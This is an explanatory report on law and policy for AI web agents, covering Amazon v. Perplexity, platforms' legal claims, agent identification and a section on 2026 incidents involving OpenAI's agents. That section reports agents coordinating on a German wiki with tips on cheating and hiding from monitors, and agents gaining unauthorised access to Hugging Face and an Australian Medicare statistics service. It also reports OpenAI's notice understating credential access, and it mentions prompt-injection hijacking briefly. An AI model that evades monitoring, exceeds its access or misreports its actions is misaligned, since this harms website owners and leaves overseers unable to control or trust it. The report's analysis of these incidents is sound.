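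Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the customer's computer but never contact Amazon's servers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the clearest description of this arrangement came from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, and that the judges found that description consistent with both companies' accounts.

The rest of the argument was about the words "access" and "whoever" in the CFAA. The Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren v. United States* that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which the judges took to mean a person or a company. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Someone therefore had to be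 using the tool to enter Amazon, and the judges decided it was the customer.

Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the agent inside the account. The judges answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers.

The Assistant being a tool doesn't mean that the customer is the only one using it. She asks for a kettle under $40, but Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant clicks. The judges' worry about customers seems a stronger reason. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, a customer who let it in could be guilty of helping to commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

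The claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

The judges also thought Amazon had shown little evidence of lasting harm. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that they considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract injury. They also expected customers to blame the Assistant for it, because the customers had chosen to use it.

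On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the judges had applied the wrong standard in reviewing Chesney's order, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The case then went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the amended complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers.

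The August ruling concerned a temporary order, so the court assessed who was likely to win on the evidence so far and did not finally decide the case. Courts outside the western states do not have to follow the ruling.

### How the court dealt with Facebook v. Power Ventures

Amazon had good reason to expect a different result, because in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. Power Ventures ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users had agreed to let it into their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent the company a warning letter and blocked it, but Power Ventures kept accessing the site.

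The case closely resembles Comet's. In both, users gave permission, the platform withdrew its own, and the company continued after a warning and a block. Kaba's letter quotes the 2016 ruling that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a platform has revoked permission. Chesney also relied on that ruling.

The August ruling did not overturn *Power Ventures*. The judges said that the earlier decision was mostly about authorisation. It had assumed, without much discussion, that Power Ventures itself accessed Facebook. They also compared Comet with a browser extension made by BrandTotal, which collected data about the advertisements that Facebook showed its users:

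| Case | Whose computer contacted the platform? | What did the software do? | Did the company access the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | The company's | Caused messages to go out on Facebook | Yes, the court assumed |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | The user's | Collected data that Meta had already sent to the user | No |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | The user's | Opened pages and placed orders | Probably not |

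The Assistant does far more than BrandTotal's extension, and its actions on the site are closer to those of Power Ventures. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it decisive that Perplexity's servers, unlike those of Power Ventures, did not communicate with the platform.

### Moving the browser to the cloud could change the result

Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so a Meta computer requests the page from the shop, rather than the customer's computer. The same is true of OpenAI's cloud browser and any other agent that runs in its provider's data centre. These companies could not use Perplexity's main defence, that its computers never contacted Amazon's.

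A hacking claim against the provider of a cloud agent therefore looks stronger, especially if the provider continues after a written warning and a block, as Power Ventures did. It could still fail if a court decides that the customer is the one accessing the shop, even through a rented computer, because she started the task and approved the purchase.

The agent's independence may also matter. The judges noted that the Assistant depends on the customer's direction and on instructions from Perplexity. If an agent instead reorders coffee whenever it predicts that a household is running low, and chooses the shop itself, it is harder to describe the customer as the person entering the shop, because she neither chose it nor gave an instruction that day. Cooley expects that more control by the provider could lead a court to a different answer.

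Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks courts will now have to examine exactly what each provider does for its users. A provider that does enough counts as the one acting, but the court did not say how much is enough. He expects inconsistent decisions and high legal costs.

The accusation in Amazon's amended complaint could be important because the August ruling depends most on Perplexity's servers not having contacted Amazon's. If Amazon proved that they had, the ruling would no longer have that basis.

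The ruling also gives providers a reason to run agents on customers' computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents use. This arrangement is the most awkward for platforms, because they cannot block the agent's IP address without blocking the customer too.

### What other claims does a platform have?

The appeal concerned only the two computer-access laws. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract).

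| Claim | Whom it would usually be against | Before the appeals court? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Whoever enters the computer without authorisation | Yes | With an agent like Comet, that is probably the customer, who has an account |
| California's computer-access law | Whoever enters or causes the entry | Yes | The same |
| Breach of contract | Whoever accepted the terms, usually the user | No | Each customer causes very little loss |
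| Interference with a contract | The agent provider | No | The platform must show that the provider knowingly caused customers to break the terms, and that this cost it money |
| Trespass to chattels (movable property, such as servers) | Whoever interferes with the servers | No | In California, the visits generally have to harm the servers or their operation |
| Unfair competition | The agent provider | No | The platform must show an unlawful or unfair practice and a loss of its own |
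| Trademark infringement | The agent provider | No | The use of the platform's name has to be likely to confuse customers |
| Breaking a digital lock, under copyright law | Whoever gets past the lock or supplies the means | No | A block on agents may not count as a lock on copyrighted work |

Interference with a contract seems the best fit for Amazon's complaint about Comet. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, and Perplexity, which knew about those terms from Amazon's warnings, supplied a product that broke them. The warnings would therefore be useful evidence even if they make no difference under the CFAA.

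This claim also lets a platform combine many small losses. Suppose Amazon loses 50 cents in advertising revenue each time an agent shops in place of a person. It would not sue one customer for 50 cents, but if Perplexity's customers made a million such purchases, a claim against Perplexity would be worth $500,000. Amazon would still have to prove that it lost 50 cents per purchase, and Perplexity could argue that some of those customers would otherwise have bought nothing.

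A trespass claim looks weaker, because a shopping agent opens a few dozen pages, which would hardly slow Amazon's servers. A small shop could have a better case against a program that overloaded its servers.

A platform also cannot easily claim that an agent trespasses on the page itself. In *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the copy of a website on a user's screen as the website owner's property for a trespass claim. Comet's agent works from screenshots of such a copy.

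Trademark law would not normally stop an agent from buying a kettle. It could apply if the agent's provider used a shop's logo in a way that made customers think the two companies were partners. Simply naming the shop where the agent placed an order would probably be lawful.

Copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks may help publishers more than shops, because publishers sell the content of their pages. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, alleging that they had bypassed technical controls to copy its content. That case is about collecting text, so it may offer little guidance on an agent that logs in for a customer.

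### Do a platform's terms bind the agent provider?

In a footnote, the appeals court said its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through terms of service "for its users". The reference to users matters because a contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Perplexity does not become a party to Amazon's terms just because its customers agreed to them.

Amazon and eBay both wrote rules on agents into their terms in 2026:

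- Amazon's Agent Policy took effect on 4 March as part of its agreement with sellers. PPC Land reports that it requires automated software to identify itself and follow Amazon's access rules. It binds a seller whose agent changes prices or answers buyers, but not a shopper.
- Shoppers come under Amazon's Conditions of Use, which already contained terms on agents when Kaba wrote his letter in 2025.
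- eBay's user agreement has named "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models among the automated tools it forbids since February. They need eBay's permission. The agreement binds people and companies that use eBay.

Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use when it blocked Meta's Muse in September, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Constantin quotes the message Muse's users saw, which said that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was citing a contract with its customers to object to Meta's product.

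An agent provider can become bound by a platform's terms in other ways, most clearly by opening its own account. Perplexity did this in 2024 when it placed orders through Amazon accounts it managed, and Amazon could hold it to the terms of those accounts. The same argument does not apply to Comet, which uses the customer's account.

A platform might also argue that a provider accepts the terms by continuing to use the website after learning about them. But the August ruling makes this argument harder in Comet's case. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, Perplexity can say that it has not used the website.

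*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows that contract claims can succeed against a company even after a hacking claim has suffered a setback. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ won its appeal on the CFAA, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping pages and using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with an agreed judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on the conduct. However, hiQ had collected the data for its own business, whereas Perplexity would argue that it only helps customers use accounts they already have.

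A platform can avoid this uncertainty by admitting only agents whose providers have signed an agreement with it. The agreement could require the provider to identify its agents, close the accounts of customers who misuse them, and pay for certain losses. The platform could then sue the provider for breach of contract, but only a platform that the provider's customers really want to use can insist on such an agreement. Meta might sign one to get Muse back into Amazon, but it has much less reason to negotiate with a kettle shop.

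Without an agreement of this kind, the customer carries most of the contractual risk. Someone who continues past a warning like the one Amazon showed Muse's users may be breaking her own contract with Amazon by using a product Meta sold her. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer, since closing her account would cost much less.

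## What happened when OpenAI's own agents misused other websites?

In spring and summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing misused other people's websites. They filled a German wiki with messages to each other, broke into Hugging Face, and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government service for health statistics. In each case, the agents bypassed limits that OpenAI or the website had set.

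OpenAI was the user, operator, agent provider and model vendor, so no customer or start-up could share the blame. Even so, the Australian agency did not learn for almost three months whose agent had visited, and OpenAI has apparently paid no fine over any of the incidents.

### Thousands of edits to a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents started using it as a message board. The agents seem to have been answering research questions under a time limit, and they left each other answers, along with tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors.

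Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives these dates, based on the report by the researchers who found the messages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a different wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up as spam |
| 16 June | A burst of about 13,000 edits in a week begins |
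| 19 June | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages, and make backup copies |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last, short series of edits on another topic |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

The totals depend on what people count. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, gives more than 15,000 edits by agents. ICTbusiness gives nearly 17,000 edits and about 18,000 posts.

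Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their findings with two colleagues 74 days after the main burst of edits stopped. The moderator had noticed the problem in early June but probably couldn't have known whom to contact.

### How strong was the evidence against OpenAI?

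The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records. They connected the agents to the company using the wiki's public pages and server logs.

About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence on its own, because editors can choose any name and language models sometimes name the wrong company as their maker. But a forger would have had to write thousands of messages on a wiki that almost nobody read.

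According to ICTbusiness, about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use Azure, so the addresses only slightly narrow down who made the edits.

The researchers also found repeated visits in the logs that they linked to OpenAI employees. This seems the strongest of the three pieces of evidence. Nobody had yet written publicly about the agents, so OpenAI's staff had little other reason to keep opening an abandoned German programming wiki. However, the visits show only that people at OpenAI were interested in the site, as they would also have been if they were investigating somebody else's agents.

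The messages also pointed to a test by an AI company, though not to a particular one. They showed agents working faster than people could and concentrating on the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. Taken together, the evidence made OpenAI by far the most likely source, but a shop owner who found the same traces in her logs could not have been certain.

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI afterwards called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system did not follow human intentions. The company said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events.

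OpenAI did not say when it learned of the edits. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

Agent activity has been harder to attribute where OpenAI has not confirmed anything. Volunteers searched for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents had used on DseWiki, and found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported in September that nobody had traced the activity on most of the new sites to any company. The volunteers could not tell from the posts who was running the agents.

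### Who noticed the other incidents, and who disclosed them?

#### Hugging Face

Press reports give different dates for the attack on Hugging Face, ranging from June to August. OpenAI invited outside investigators from the nonprofit evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, who concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it first. OpenAI confirmed its part five days later, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). By 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, was citing OpenAI's test in a public warning. Hugging Face must therefore have announced the attack by 19 July, less than two weeks after the start of the period the investigators studied.

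#### The Medicare statistics service

The Australian case took much longer. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model could not find the figure, it gained non-public access to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

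Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
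| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. About four weeks later, it emailed the agency at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours after it was sent, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI had failed to reach the right people at the agency, much as Hugging Face had not known whom to call at an AI company.

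The email also appears to have understated what happened. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of that statement. Services Australia would have needed to know about the credentials, because an agency normally replaces passwords and keys that an intruder has obtained.

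OpenAI's models had also accessed data at three other Australian agencies. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI notified the institute a day after Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published evidence of attacks on it. The material the agents downloaded from the institute appears to have been public.

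#### American government sites

OpenAI itself disclosed on 25 September that its models had accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) describes the information as publicly available. OpenAI found no access to SEC accounts and no changes to SEC data. The disclosure came out of OpenAI's continuing review, two days after both Albanese's announcement and Transluce's report. It is unclear how much time passed between the visits and the disclosure.

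Outsiders found other cases. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff discovered that agents had used other people's access keys to collect data from an FBI crime statistics site, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*. The researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, listed 55 websites that it believed OpenAI's agents had targeted between March and 20 September. It said most of the data was public. When Smalley wrote about the list on 1 October, no outside expert had confirmed it, and OpenAI said much of the activity was routine research.

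Only one of the three more serious incidents became public within weeks, and it was the one the victim detected itself. At DseWiki and Services Australia, outsiders depended on OpenAI to disclose what had happened or on researchers to find the evidence by chance.

### What ended the activity?

DseWiki's moderator worked alone, deleting pages in alphabetical order, while the agents made copies. The moderator had little chance of keeping up with roughly 1,900 new edits a day.

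Other measures might have worked better, although there is no sign that the moderator tried them. Blocking edits from Azure's addresses would have stopped all but about 250 of the 17,000 edits, unless the agents had found another route. It would have had almost no effect on genuine editors, who made about two edits a year. A limit of 50 edits a day for the whole site wouldn't have affected them either. Requiring a password might only have slowed the agents down, since they created accounts on other services, according to Asymmetric Security.

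The main burst of edits stopped on 22 June. The usual explanation, that OpenAI stopped the agents, is an inference. Nolan reports that the edits ended abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI web addresses, which the researchers took as evidence that employees had discovered the activity and intervened. But Seetharaman and Satter describe the employees' visits as coming after the episode, in which case they could not have prompted a shutdown. The agents' test may simply have finished. The edits resumed briefly on 1 July, which suggests that if OpenAI did intervene in June, it did not stop every agent.

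If the researchers are right, some people at OpenAI knew about the wiki more than ten weeks before the public did. That would be earlier than Reuters' sources suggested when they said "weeks".

Services Australia did not know about the agent's visit to its website, so it did nothing to end it. The agent was active for about an hour early one morning and presumably left when its task ended. Services Australia started to fix the weakness only in September. The government then ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

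After Hugging Face had contained the attack, OpenAI disabled the unreleased model involved and paused key parts of its AI training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). A model vendor can therefore restrict its own operations, at least temporarily and on terms it chooses.

OpenAI announced stricter controls on 18 August, but these may not have ended the problem. Transluce found evidence of similar activity until at least 16 September, including failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange. Transluce was working from outside OpenAI, so some of that activity may have come from someone else's agents.

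### What has OpenAI borne since?

OpenAI has apologised several times. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched the matter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

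OpenAI says it has also added network restrictions for its agents, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access. Kwon told the inquiry that staff can now stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to. OpenAI promised Australia a taskforce of local experts, who are due to propose better reporting rules and security measures by the end of the year. It also offered Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund.

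The official response has gone furthest in Australia. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, set up a rapid review of how the government had prepared for and responded to the breach, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

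The recommendations also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could matter a good deal where a company's own agent does the damage. Hacking laws usually require someone to have intended the access, and OpenAI says it never intended it. For a "failure to prevent" offence, prosecutors typically need to show only that the company did not take adequate steps to prevent the harm.

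Australia also plans a regulator that could fine the companies behind the most advanced AI models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government has not yet specified the penalties and that it is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke existing Australian law. Information Age expects legislation in 2027. These measures could cost OpenAI money after a future incident but do not punish it for this one.

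A parliamentary committee went further in its early advice to Albanese on 12 October, calling for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about DseWiki, but would not say when it received the report. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. He promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives in November.

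OpenAI also let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident, but it controlled what they could see. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI did not pay them. Their review did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. METR (2026) explains that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on a company's goodwill for future access, which could discourage them from pressing it too hard.

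As of early December 2026, no fine against OpenAI over these incidents seems to have become public, and none of the affected websites appears to have sued. A hacking claim would avoid the difficulty Amazon had with Perplexity, because OpenAI had no customer who could count as the one entering the site. But a lawsuit would probably cost a volunteer wiki far more than the damage did. The most expensive consequence so far may well have been OpenAI's self-imposed two-week training pause.

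### Would incident-reporting laws have required disclosure?

Three laws are relevant, and they differ in when they took effect and how quickly a company must report:

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
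| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, according to Nolan | The EU's AI Office |

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He is probably right about California's law, though one part of it comes close to covering them.

SB 53 requires AI developers to report any "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which none of these cases caused. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. DseWiki arguably fits that description, because the agents exchanged advice on hiding from OpenAI's monitors. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths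 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did, and could reasonably decide that agents swapping answers on a wiki did not meet that test. The Medicare breach seems even further from the definition, because the agent is not known to have deceived anyone at OpenAI.

New York's law was not yet in force. Even if it had been, its shorter deadline would not have helped unless the event met the law's definition of an incident, which largely follows California's.

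The EU's rules are harder to apply. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to someone's health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but messages on a dormant wiki seem unlikely to. The Act also generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover an internal model like the one in the Medicare case. OpenAI nevertheless reported the DseWiki case to the Commission, perhaps because it read its duty broadly or wanted to be cautious.

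Even a law that clearly covered the Medicare breach would have had a limited effect, because a company can report only what it has discovered, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover this breach. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August instead of writing on 10 September, which would have saved 26 of the 83 days. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring of the agents or the website.

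The reports also go to public authorities, not to the affected website. California does not have to publish the reports it receives, and the Commission would not even give the date of OpenAI's report. OpenAI could therefore comply fully while DseWiki's moderator kept deleting pages without knowing whose agents were writing them.

Australia's proposed standards would cover more, requiring rapid notice to the government of "misaligned behavior", which would include the wiki and Medicare incidents even though nobody was hurt. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations the government accepted only ask officials to consider a reporting rule, and that they set no start date.

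## Why would an agent identify itself, and should it be made to?

An agent that identifies itself can use websites that welcome agents, but it is also easier for other sites to refuse. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus gives its name. Agent providers therefore have a reason to hide their agents from the sites that object to them most. A law could require every agent to identify itself, but sites could then block any agent they chose, including those that people use for research or because of a disability.

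### When does hiding pay?

A provider that cares only about money would have its agent identify itself if:

```
value of access when identified
    > value of access when hidden − (chance of being caught × loss if caught)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider earns a $1 commission on each purchase, even when its agent is hidden, as long as nobody notices. Sites catch one hidden visit in ten, and each one caught costs the provider $3: the lost commission plus $2 for dealing with the customer's complaint. A hidden visit is then worth an average of 70 cents ($1 minus 10% of $3).

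| Site's policy | Value if identified | Value if hidden | Provider's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomes identified agents | $1.00 | $0.70 | Identify |
| Admits half of them | $0.50 | $0.70 | Hide |
| Refuses them all | $0 | $0.70 | Hide |
| Refuses them all, and catches 40% of hidden visits | $0 | −$0.20 | Stay away |

A site that refuses all agents can drive them away by detecting them better, but it cannot give them a reason to identify themselves. A site that welcomes agents also has to check for hidden ones, because if it never catches them, hiding earns the full $1 and saves the provider the work of setting up signatures.

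The provider can also decide site by site whether to identify its agents. Suppose 30 of every 100 visits go to sites that refuse agents. Identifying everywhere earns the provider $70, and so does hiding everywhere. Identifying at the sites that accept agents and hiding at the rest earns $91. A law that required identification everywhere would therefore cost this provider $21 per 100 visits, and its customers would lose the 27 purchases that hidden agents would have completed at the sites that refuse them.

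A provider has more reason to hide its agent if someone else bears the loss. When a shop closes the customer's account, the provider may lose only its $1 commission, so hiding the agent is worth 90 cents to the provider.

Real sites seem to differ in this way. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site sets out its rules for agents, and predicts that the file will appeal mainly to sites that provide information or services. Sites that depend on advertising can lose revenue even when agents behave well. eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* similarly distinguishes Amazon, which sells a lot of advertising, from smaller shops that may welcome agents that bring them sales.

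A penalty for hiding can also backfire. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires creators to label AI-generated content, detects violations imperfectly and punishes those it finds. When AI quality is low, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI and doesn't improve the content. When AI quality is high, audiences' distrust of the label and the cost of enforcement reduce the overall quality of content. The model is about content, not agents, but an honest agent faces a similar penalty if sites distrust everything that identifies itself as an agent.

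### The case for compulsory identification

Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". It compares them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. Operating openly and respecting decisions are separate demands, because an agent could identify itself and still ignore a refusal. Kaba connected them in his letter to Perplexity, writing that transparency "protects a service provider's right to monitor AI agents and restrict conduct" that harms customers, and makes a dialogue between the companies possible. But the shop's power to restrict an agent is also the main reason for the agent's provider to hide it.

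Network companies argue more generally that identification helps sites choose which visitors to serve. Cloudflare gives the example of a service that can handle 100 requests a second and receives 200. If it cannot tell visitors apart, it may have to drop requests at random, including those from visitors it wants. Meunier and Major add that signatures protect agents from impersonators and let sites offer different levels of service to people and automated visitors. However, their draft lets each agent choose whether to sign and each site decide how to treat it. Agents would have to sign only if a law required it or a site turned away unsigned visitors.

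*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to identify both themselves and whoever authorised them. An agent that uses a customer's real password but carries no identification looks the same to a platform as a malicious bot. The platform has no way to confirm that the customer gave permission, so it cannot be expected to respect that permission.

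Others propose registering agents, much as companies register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with two levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration also records the agent's function, the party responsible for it, the data it may access and how autonomous it is. In return, that party gets some legal protection.

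The legal protection could make registration worthwhile even if websites offered nothing in return. Werbach's scheme also includes a bond, which is money deposited in advance, and a procedure for resolving disputes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying every registered agent to an identified person or company. This would be important if identifiers were as easy to get as throwaway accounts, because, as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out, an agent entrusted with other people's money could then keep the money and start again under a new identity.

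### Should the shopper or the shop choose the software?

Amazon's critics start from the idea that a browser works for its user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a technologist who used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compares agents with ad blockers. It argues that if Amazon can require Comet to identify itself and then refuse it, another site could do the same to a browser that blocks advertisements. The post also defends Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string because Vivaldi and Brave often use it too, for compatibility. However, compatibility doesn't justify omitting a separate signature.

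The comparison with ad blockers is stronger for an agent that only reads pages than for one that places orders, because an ad blocker mostly changes what its user sees. Educated Guesswork also concedes that the user does not always initiate the requests her computer sends. A provider could send the browser commands that the user never asked for.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, supported Amazon in court. Like Judge Chesney, it argues that a customer's permission cannot replace the site owner's. The appeals court left that question open.

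The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, were more concerned about the penalty. In the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that Amazon's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would let any platform create criminal liability by sending a letter. Jake Karr of the Knight Institute called the August ruling "a win for user control". The brief's argument against using a hacking law this way is persuasive, but it does not rule out a disclosure law with modest fines.

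Amazon also says identification is necessary for security, because attackers can hijack Comet with hidden instructions. Educated Guesswork accepts that nobody fully knows how to prevent this. An attacker could even hide the instructions in a product photo on Amazon. But ordinary browsers have serious security flaws too, and the post questions whether Amazon is as worried about those. Identification could still reduce the risk of hijacking, because a shop that knew an agent was placing an order could ask the customer to confirm a new delivery address.

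### Is Amazon protecting customers or advertising?

Perplexity thinks Amazon's motive is advertising. In a statement quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results, and influencing your purchasing decisions". An agent looking for the best kettle can ignore sponsored listings. Amazon took in $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and eMarketer expects more than $83 billion for the year.

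*Delegation Rights* (2026) makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that a ban on all user-authorised agents may protect a platform from a new intermediary between it and its customers.

Amazon responds that the agent serves customers badly. Kaba wrote that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. These are real disadvantages, but customers who chose Comet can judge them for themselves and can go back to shopping by hand.

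Advertising also gives Amazon a fairer reason to want to recognise agents. According to eMarketer, Amazon argued that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers. Identification would help Amazon do this without banning the agents.

### Researchers, small developers and disabled people

Some research works only if the website's operator does not know about it. The ACLU's brief describes researchers who planned to create fictitious users on housing and job sites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. If their software had to identify itself, a site could treat it differently and invalidate the test.

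The brief also cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed feared that X would sue them. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress protect public-interest research that respects privacy. This protection would reduce the fear of lawsuits, but a law requiring agents to identify themselves would need a separate exemption to let testers stay hidden from the site they are testing.

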